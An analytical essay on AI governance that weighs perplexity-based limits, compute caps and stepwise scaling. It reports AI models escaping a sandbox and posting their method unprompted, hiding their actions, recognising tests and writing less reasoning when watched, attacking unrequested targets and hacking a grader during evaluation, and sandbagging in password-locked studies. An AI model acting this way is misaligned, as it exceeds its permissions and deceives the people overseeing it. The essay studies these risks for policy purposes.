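Anthropic says in the system card that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from earlier versions when it first deployed them internally. It had also shared those versions with some outside pilot users. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. The model succeeded by gaining broad internet access, which the system was meant to prevent. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic stresses that the model never reached its own weights and so had not fully escaped.

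Anthropic's automated tests had not shown how serious the incidents could be, because it was hard to reproduce the long working sessions on networked computers in which they occurred. Monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar behaviour, but its implications for real use were unclear. Rarity also made the problem harder to detect. Anthropic found clear cases of the model hiding what it had done in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a review of 10,000 transcripts would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a case.

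Anthropic attributes most of the risk to the model's greater capability and to people using it more freely as a result. The new model was safer than Opus 4.6 by Anthropic's measures of character. So a developer could have forecast the benchmark scores correctly and tested the model's intentions, and still underestimated what would happen once staff began to rely on it. Anthropic judged the risk manageable in the end but called the surprise a concerning precedent.

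On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, a level of cyber risk in its safety framework. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing it two days later. The August notice came before release, but OpenAI had by then trained Astra far enough for its cyber skill to be in question, and the notice was not a prediction made from smaller models.

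Rodriguez (2026), an interviewer who has covered the debate over slowing AI, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. By her account, they told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez objects that safety checks triggered by dangerous capabilities usually take effect when a model is already close to dangerous, and that someone could steal the model, or it might try to escape, before the checks are finished.

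## OpenAI's published loss figures and its proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. In his post, "Perplexity and Intelligence", he argued that new skills emerge as the loss falls, that nobody can tell beforehand which skills they will be, and that developers should therefore agree on limits. This is much of the case for a cap, and Pachocki works at one of the companies a cap would bind, though he would set the limit partly in loss rather than in compute.

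### The series

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training text, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The post gives the results as log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, assumes these are natural logarithms, and the perplexities in this table are based on the same assumption.

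| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Skill that Pachocki attaches to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | later models | "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | a model he does not name | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
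| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | future models | unknown |

Code is repetitive, which helps explain why these values are so far below the perplexity of about 9 at which Du's models began to answer exam questions. The two scales can't be compared. Pachocki doesn't place GPT-2 or GPT-3 on his scale, because their training text makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

The plot covers 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

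Even during the slow stretch, the loss fell unevenly. At 0.022 a year, it would fall by about 0.07 in three years, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Most of the early improvement therefore came in that one step, and a long flat stretch followed. Mowshowitz also sees little difference on the plot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. He notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores.

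Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, which OpenAI let Microsoft use. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman puts this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models can be compared directly because both companies use the same tokenizer.

### What Pachocki proposes

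Pachocki distinguishes between creating a model's latent abilities, which happens in pretraining, and eliciting them later. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that loss is the best measure of progress there. Benchmarks go out of date within a few generations of models, but OpenAI has tracked loss throughout.

Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI staff had tested their models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving the problems one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining itself, possibly as soon as 2027. Models would then find ways to lower the loss, and the resulting models would be better at finding more. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not by enough to keep pace.

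He therefore asks for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down for signs of misconduct. An industry standard would specify the limit and the milestone required to cross it, and further limits would follow.

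He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.7 window, and how to look for flaws in the arguments that these models are safe, before anyone uses them. He expects that the models will be harder to audit and will more often detect that they are being tested.

The proposal gives no number or date for the first limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Pachocki expects new skills to appear in the window, but he does not say that the limit should lie there. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A developer could therefore support the idea without accepting any particular restriction.

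The missing number matters because recent progress has been fast. At the rate since February 2026, a developer would go from 0.76 to the window in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

Staff at METR welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure that perplexity is the right metric but considered it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would apply however little compute a developer needed to reach it, while a limit on compute would restrict developers unequally because some recipes, such as Magic's, need far less compute to reach the same loss.

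Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own pretraining loss. That loss has also fallen over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for them.

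### The four weaknesses he lists

Pachocki's first weakness is that developers train on different mixtures of text and test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Microsoft got round this only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and shared its tokenizer. Suleyman suggests that other companies report bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

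L is the loss per token in natural-logarithm units. Companies would still need common test data, and any company that receives the data could train on it, by accident or on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks comparison between companies can wait, because how the loss changes within one family of models is more informative at first.

The second weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports a related point from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model lowers its loss when it learns to predict a common mistake.

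Loss also doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning has drastically increased models' capabilities without reducing their perplexity. This is a serious problem for a limit, because a developer that stops at the agreed loss can keep improving the same base model through reinforcement learning. On Mowshowitz's reading of the plot, if the industry had agreed in 2023 to a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have constrained OpenAI very little until late 2025. OpenAI could still have developed the reasoning models that came out in between.

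The last weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, but he expects each small reduction to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. The scaling law shows how much the floor matters. Suppose a developer keeps the same recipe and the exponent is 0.12, the value implied by Bhagia's fit for MMLU.

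| Assumed floor | Share of the reducible loss removed in going from 0.76 to 0.70 | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 per cent | about 3 times |
| 0.6 | 38 per cent | about 50 times |

A limit of 0.70 could therefore be one training run or several generations away. If Pachocki is right about what happens near the floor, developers who set limits at equal intervals of loss would also allow progressively larger steps in capability.

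### Whether the curve has the right shape

A change of tokenizer may partly explain the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched with GPT-4o to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the plot does not correct for this change.

If the old tokenizer divides a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss on the file is 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. That increase of 0.05 is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so an uncorrected plot would hide real progress of that size. Both models would have the same loss in bits per byte, 0.33. The new tokenizer can't account for the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI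 changed its tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 (an illustrative figure), the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.015, and the average over a million has a standard error of 0.0015. Tokens in a program are not independent, so the true errors would be larger. An error of 0.015 is well below the fall of roughly 0.1 that the recent rate implies for 2026, but it is nearly as large as the 0.02 width of the 0.68 to 0.7 window.

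The choice of code as test data is harder to correct for. A developer that puts more code in its training text will probably get a lower loss on code, even if its model hasn't improved at biology or law. Pachocki's reason for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 applies to some extent whenever the mix of training data changes. A company could also get round a limit by training on less code, so that its loss stayed above the agreed level while its model improved in other fields.

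Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5* record OpenAI staff calling the internal codebase their best held-out test and joking that a model is its loss on that code. This makes it less likely that Pachocki chose this measure from many possible ones because it best fitted his argument.

If the steep fall is real, it may still be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud in similar terms at about the time the curve bends. After the fix, OpenAI could have used compute it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

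Pachocki's explanation is compatible with this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI systems did contribute to the design of the latest models. If most of the fall came from a backlog, which will run out, extending the steep line to predict when models will reach the window would be a mistake.

### Whether loss determines the skills

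Pachocki matched the skills to the loss levels after the models existed. He could have done the same with any quantity that has moved steadily in one direction since 2022. For example, matching fluent conversation, step-by-step reasoning and original mathematics to the release dates of OpenAI's models would put them in the same order. Mowshowitz raises this objection when he asks how much of the correlation between loss and mathematical skill exists only because everything in AI improves over time.

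His comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 is stronger evidence against a close link. If their loss was nearly the same, then most of the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a second example. GPT-5.5 could finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. A regulator who knew only that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 would have had no reason to expect this.

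The figures also cast doubt on the claim that cybersecurity skill emerges at a loss of 0.8. Microsoft's comparison implies that GPT-5.6 Sol had a loss of about 0.82, and the older GPT-5.5 probably had a loss at least as high. Yet GPT-5.5 already exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin. Pachocki could answer that he means the greater skill of later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level of cyber risk. In that case, the loss at which the skill "emerges" depends on how much skill one requires.

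He has a better reply to the examples of post-training. He says GPT-4's pretraining gave it the latent ability to reason step by step, and OpenAI needed further work to turn that ability into a reasoning model. Loss would then indicate what a base model could become with enough elicitation. This is plausible, but it makes loss less useful as a warning, because developers may not discover what a given loss permits until long after they have passed it. It also means no one can refute the claim by pointing to a model that lacks the skill, since its developers might not yet have found how to bring it out.

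The mathematical results are the most persuasive part of Pachocki's case, since OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year before the outcome clearly changed. But solving an open problem is scored all-or-nothing, so earlier models might have been completing more and more of each proof without finishing any, much as Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of AISI's simulated attack. Pachocki gives no partial results for those earlier models. He also doesn't say how much the post-training, or the computation allowed for each problem, changed along with the base model.

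Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which skills would fall where on this axis, which agrees with Pachocki's own account that it was "not at all clear a priori". People outside OpenAI couldn't have made such a prediction because they had never seen the axis. OpenAI's staff could have, but the absence of a recorded forecast doesn't show that they tried and failed. Yudkowsky's remark is good evidence that nobody had a working theory linking loss to particular skills, but we can infer little from it about forecasts that use partial scores or success rates on a named task.

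### A prediction that could fail

The prediction of "further transformative capabilities" in the window from 0.68 to 0.7 is weak, because almost any impressive result from a model in that window would confirm it. Pachocki bases the window on recent progress and gives no calculation.

Before it trains its next base model, OpenAI could make a stronger prediction by publishing the loss it expects, a skill that current models lack, and the score it expects at that loss. For example, it might predict that a model with a loss of 0.70 will solve at least 20 of a sealed list of 100 open mathematical problems within a fixed budget, and that a model with a loss of 0.74 will solve fewer than five. To show that loss improves the prediction, the forecast would have to be more accurate than one based only on the date. Other developers would have reason not to rely on the loss scale if the forecast clearly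 failed, though a single success would not establish a law.

OpenAI could separate the effects of loss and post-training with an experiment on existing models. It would take base models with losses of about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.76, give them all the same post-training and the same budget for each problem, and run the same tests. If the skills still appeared in order and at well-separated levels, that would strongly support Pachocki's account. If the weaker base models nearly caught up, most of the recent gains would be due to post-training.

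Microsoft's model allows a test across companies. If loss on this code measures general ability, MAI-2 Base should become about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol after similar post-training, including in fields far from programming. Someone could record the expected scores before Microsoft finishes post-training the model.

Skills that nobody can name need a different kind of test. An outside group could fix a broad set of tasks in advance and test models with losses of 0.78, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.68 on them. The group could then compare the number of large gains between 0.70 and 0.68 with the number between 0.78 and 0.76, a step of the same size.

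## Whether an unlocated danger point justifies a cap at today's scale

Developers can forecast some skills but have no way to forecast one that nobody has identified, so they can only partly locate the danger point. Whether that justifies a fixed cap on training depends on what else people can do about a danger without knowing the scale at which it could appear.

### The case for a cap now

An advocate of a cap can accept every successful forecast in the literature and still support the cap, because a single unforeseen skill could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if developers could perfectly forecast nine dangerous skills, they wouldn't know whether there are ten or fifty in total, and a larger training run could produce any they had missed.

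Tests after training might make up for not knowing where the danger point is, but harm can come before the tests are finished. In July 2026, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, though he gives no calculation for that timeline.

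The incident is better evidence than his forecast because the harm arose during the evaluation itself. Testing in isolation protects people only if the isolation holds. Internal use carries a similar risk, as Anthropic found with early versions of Mythos Preview.

The remaining argument is that people have experience with models of the present size but not with larger ones. Suppose developers have trained and used 50 models at about this scale without a catastrophe. If every such model had the same independent chance of causing one, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a chance above about 6 per cent per model. This is weak reassurance, but there is no such record for models ten times larger.

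A cap at today's scale is the highest limit a government could set without relying on a forecast or on tests of models that don't exist yet. Its advocates don't have to claim that danger begins just above it.

### Proposed limits

The most detailed proposal would set the limit well below today's scale. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three co-authors, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It would allow monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

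The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and less than half that used for PaLM, which Google trained in 2022. New models would have to be smaller than ones developers built four years ago, although people could keep using current AI applications that are safe. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration could hardly break the ban.

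In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest limiting hardware, so that nobody has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They set the limit this low because, they argue, nobody knows how to calculate how many chips would be fatal. In their view, humanity might survive a higher limit but has no good reason to find out how much higher.

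In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. He chose compute because governments can measure it and enforce a limit. A training limit alone would leave a gap, because a trained model can often solve harder problems when it uses more computation on each. He wants to prevent systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence while allowing powerful tools that lack one of these.

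Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's and about 26 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Leading companies no longer publish the compute of their largest runs, so outsiders can't say with confidence how close those runs are to Aguirre's limit. A government that wanted to cap training at exactly today's scale would first have to make the companies disclose those figures.

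Some politicians would restrict AI without setting a numerical cap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. To enforce it, officials would have to determine before a model was built whether humans could control it, and nobody can yet do that.

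### Choosing a number

The caps proposed by MIRI and Aguirre differ by a factor of a thousand. Given that gap, a critic could object that not knowing where danger begins is no better a reason for a cap of 10^24 FLOP than for one of 10^23 or 10^27.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made a similar complaint about existing rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A 2023 US executive order had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act set one of 10^25. Models above either threshold faced duties such as reporting but were not banned. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to some small recent models that outperform much larger, older ones. She preferred thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

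Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year, but for a narrower purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds* they call compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend using it as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine. They argue that other evidence should then determine what the developer has to do. A cap restricts training based on compute alone, so their argument doesn't support one.

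A single compute threshold would be crude, and the American order did not rely on one. It set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in biology. A cap on the largest language models would not cover such a model.

Advocates can reply that a limit need not mark the danger point to reduce the chance of crossing it. Suppose all anyone knows is that the danger point lies somewhere in the next three orders of magnitude of compute, with each equal ratio equally likely. The chance that multiplying compute by m crosses it is then

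P(m) = log₁₀(m)/3

If the danger point lies within a range of three orders of magnitude, a doubling has a 10 per cent chance of crossing it and a tenfold increase has a 33 per cent chance. If the range is ten orders of magnitude, a doubling has a 3 per cent chance. Nobody has evidence for either width, but a lower limit is safer than a higher one on any such assumption.

This reply supports low limits in general, but it gives no reason to stop at today's scale rather than that of a year ago or a year from now. If the first doubling passes without danger, the chance that the second crosses the danger point is slightly higher, about 11 per cent, because the same uncertainty is now spread over a shorter range. Today's scale is special only because it is the largest reached so far without disaster, and that limit rises whenever a developer trains a larger model and nothing terrible happens.

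In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that danger begins at some unknown threshold, and that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Good safeguards don't remove a dangerous skill, so they don't move the danger point, but they do change what happens after a developer passes it.

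In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes they will be enough for stronger ones, or how Amodei would find out in time to stop if he were wrong. That is a fair criticism of a policy that lets developers continue unless they come to believe they can't do so safely.

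### Progress under a fixed cap

Models can become more capable even if training compute is held constant. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two colleagues, examines techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and programs that let it work in steps. It estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most techniques matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These figures come from models that are now old, and developers have since achieved much larger gains with reinforcement learning.

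Pretraining itself also becomes more efficient. A team at Epoch AI led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty of 5 to 14 months. If efficiency doubles every h months, a model trained at a fixed cap C after t months is equivalent to one trained at the start with

C·2^(t/h)

If training efficiency doubles every eight months, a run at the cap could achieve in four years what would take 64 times as much compute today. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time, that factor ranges from about 11 to nearly 800. Magic's more recent estimate of its own savings suggests that gains of this size remain possible.

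A cap might slow this progress, because some improvements show their full value only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that such improvements produced most of the historical gain. At small scale, the team could account for less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas if the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, the improvement would have been tens of thousands-fold. If they are right, researchers who could train only small models would find fewer improvements and have more trouble recognising the good ones.

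Anthropic's recent experience suggests that small-scale work still contributes something. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model in November 2026 but continued smaller experiments. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Existing models could still give that help under a cap on new training.

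Yudkowsky proposes lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP after four years to compensate. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in about four weeks. Someone could then break the ban with a cluster too small to need registration, so the hardware threshold for registration would have to fall too, until it covered equipment that many laboratories own for other reasons.

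MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and his co-authors believe their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but concede that new methods could weaken it. This answer is consistent, but it goes much further than a cap on training, because governments would have to restrict ideas and small experiments, which are harder to detect than large data centers.

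### A danger point already passed

A cap at today's scale also assumes that today's scale is safe. Existing models may have a dangerous skill that nobody has brought out, or another model trained at the same scale may acquire one by chance, as in Zhao's experiments. In either case, a cap would allow developers to keep training models at a dangerous scale, and might persuade the public that the problem has been solved.

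Yudkowsky and Soares respond by proposing a lower limit, and the MIRI draft also sets one. A lower limit restricts new models but leaves existing ones in place. If someone has stolen a copy of a model's weights, a later treaty on training does not recover it. The useful measures at that point concern security and access.

Amodei's account of the November delay gives some idea of how much of this work remained. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. These steps reduce the danger from Anthropic's existing models as well as its next one. A flat cap gives a company more time to take such steps, but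 no incentive to take them quickly.

The possibility that we have already passed the danger point mainly weakens the claim that stopping here would be safe. It does not favour continuing to scale either, because if present models already have a dangerous skill, larger ones will probably have it more reliably and may have others.

### Tests that miss a skill

If skills grow gradually, developers might not need to know the danger point beforehand. They could watch a dangerous skill improve, stop training while it was still weak, and add safeguards. The partial scores on AISI's simulated attacks show what an early warning could look like. For skills that have been identified and can be tested well, this is the best argument against a flat cap.

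Whether an unlocated danger point justifies a cap at today's scale depends on whether tests can measure what a model is able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release.

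Suppose that a test exposes a certain kind of misconduct with probability d if the model does not recognise the test, and never does so if it does. If the model recognises a share r of the tests, and each test is independent, the chance that at least one of n tests exposes the misconduct is

1 − (1 − d·(1 − r))^n

With d = 0.3 and ten tests, the chance is 97 per cent if the model recognises none of them and 80 per cent if it recognises half, roughly as Astra did. More tests would make up the difference if recognition were independent from one test to the next, but it probably isn't. A model that has learned to spot an artificial feature will recognise every test that contains it, so running more of those tests would reveal no more than running one.

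A model's ability to recognize a test is a greater problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may mislead its developers about what it will do elsewhere. To hide a skill, it would also have to fail on purpose, and training can make that difficult. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Finetuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full skill without the password. But these models had learned a simple rule and were not trying to resist the finetuning. The method also requires demonstrations, which testers lack for a skill no person or model has.

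Weak elicitation can produce the same error without any deception by the model. Davidson's figures indicate how large the error could be. If testers lack a technique worth five times the training compute, their results describe what a well-equipped user could do with a model trained on one-fifth of the compute. If the developer then trains a model on four times the compute, that model is in effect at twenty times the level the tests covered.

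In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman acknowledge that more capable models have become increasingly difficult to monitor. If this trend continues, tests will become less informative at the model sizes where people need them most. That doesn't prove that danger is close, but it weakens the argument for relying on tests to find out.

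### Steps with tests between them

The alternative to a flat cap is a limit that rises in steps. A developer trains a model only moderately larger than the last one, tests it, and goes further only if the tests show nothing alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a dilemma in which governments that act before they have good evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. A stepwise limit is meant to ease this dilemma by allowing some progress in order to get evidence that no one can obtain from smaller models.

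The right size of step depends on how far ahead a warning reaches. Let w be the ratio between the compute at which a skill becomes dangerous and the lowest compute at which a test or forecast gives warning. Let s be the increase in compute from one model to the next, and g the further increase that would match any improvement in elicitation before the next round of tests. If the current model gives no warning, the next one stays below the danger point as long as

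s·g < w

Anthropic followed similar reasoning in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023). It promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, and at least every three months to catch gains from finetuning. It also planned to set its warning thresholds so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. In the inequality, s is 4 and w is 6, which leaves 1.5 for g. One technique as good as most of those Davidson's team surveyed would exceed that margin if it arrived between two evaluations.

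Anthropic could not measure w for a skill that no model had. Based on Snell's later results, w would be just over 4 for MMLU but just under 2 for CommonsenseQA, so a fourfold step would barely stay within w for MMLU and would exceed it for CommonsenseQA. The hint method reached much further ahead, but its best result was on school mathematics, not on a dangerous skill.

For a skill nobody has named, w is unknown and may be no more than 1, in which case nobody would see a warning before the danger point. Small steps still limit the overshoot, because a developer who scales up fourfold at a time can pass the danger point by at most a factor of four before testing the model. But even a small overshoot can cause a catastrophe if the model does harm before testers find the skill.

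Smaller steps also take longer. A developer that wants to increase compute a hundredfold needs four steps if each is at most fourfold, and seven if each is at most twofold. With three months of testing after each step, testing takes 12 months in the first case and 21 in the second. A company with competitors therefore has a reason to take larger steps or shorten the tests.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February, replaced the fixed interval of compute with Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. The reports can cover changes that a count of training compute would miss, including better tools and wider use of a model inside the company. But the new schedule no longer fixes how much effective compute can grow between assessments. If effective compute grows twelvefold in a year (an illustrative rate), it grows by a factor of about 3.5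 in six months, which is close to the old interval. If the rate of progress doubles, it grows twelvefold in six months. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed makes this a practical concern.

The revision also removed the company's unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. A stepwise limit needs such a promise, or a law in its place, because tests can't protect anyone if the developer continues after a bad result.

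### The statements of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits that would depend on safeguards. Neither asked for a flat cap.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no incident had caused the delay. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety work can continue during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

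The delay postpones pretraining, but Anthropic can still train a model as large as it originally intended. The extra weeks reduce the risk only if the company uses them to improve something that matters at the new scale. Better protection against theft is one such improvement, whether or not anyone can forecast the model's capabilities.

The value of the 14-day wait depends on how much realistic testing fits into it. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 long working sessions. If testers can run 10,000 such sessions a day, they have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 14 days. If they can run only 100 a day, the chance is about 1 per cent. The wait begins after training and covers only one use of the model, so it does not protect against harm during training or in other work inside the company.

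Amodei suggests that legislation require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. UA.News reports that he compares this mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Reactor operators know the critical threshold and can measure how close the reactor is to it. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI research, so an agency would have much less information when deciding whether to extend the wait.

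He also considers two ways of slowing the most powerful models directly. One would limit the compute that companies use to increase capabilities. He prefers the other, which WPXI quotes as "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI points out that the essay proposes no values for them.

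A capability threshold avoids Hooker's objection to compute thresholds, because it would cover a small model with a dangerous skill but not a large harmless one. But an agency needs a forecast or a test of the partly trained model to block its training. If the agency blocks only deployment, the model already exists. A capability threshold is therefore no better than the tests for it, and no one can write one for a skill that hasn't been named.

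Altman and Brockman propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with the criteria for the first threshold focusing on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as Pachocki had eight days earlier.

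Despite the weaknesses Pachocki listed, perplexity has a relevant advantage. Developers measure it on the base model without having to elicit a skill, so weak elicitation does not distort the result. The statement gives no number for the first limit, and Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). UA.News adds that OpenAI does not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

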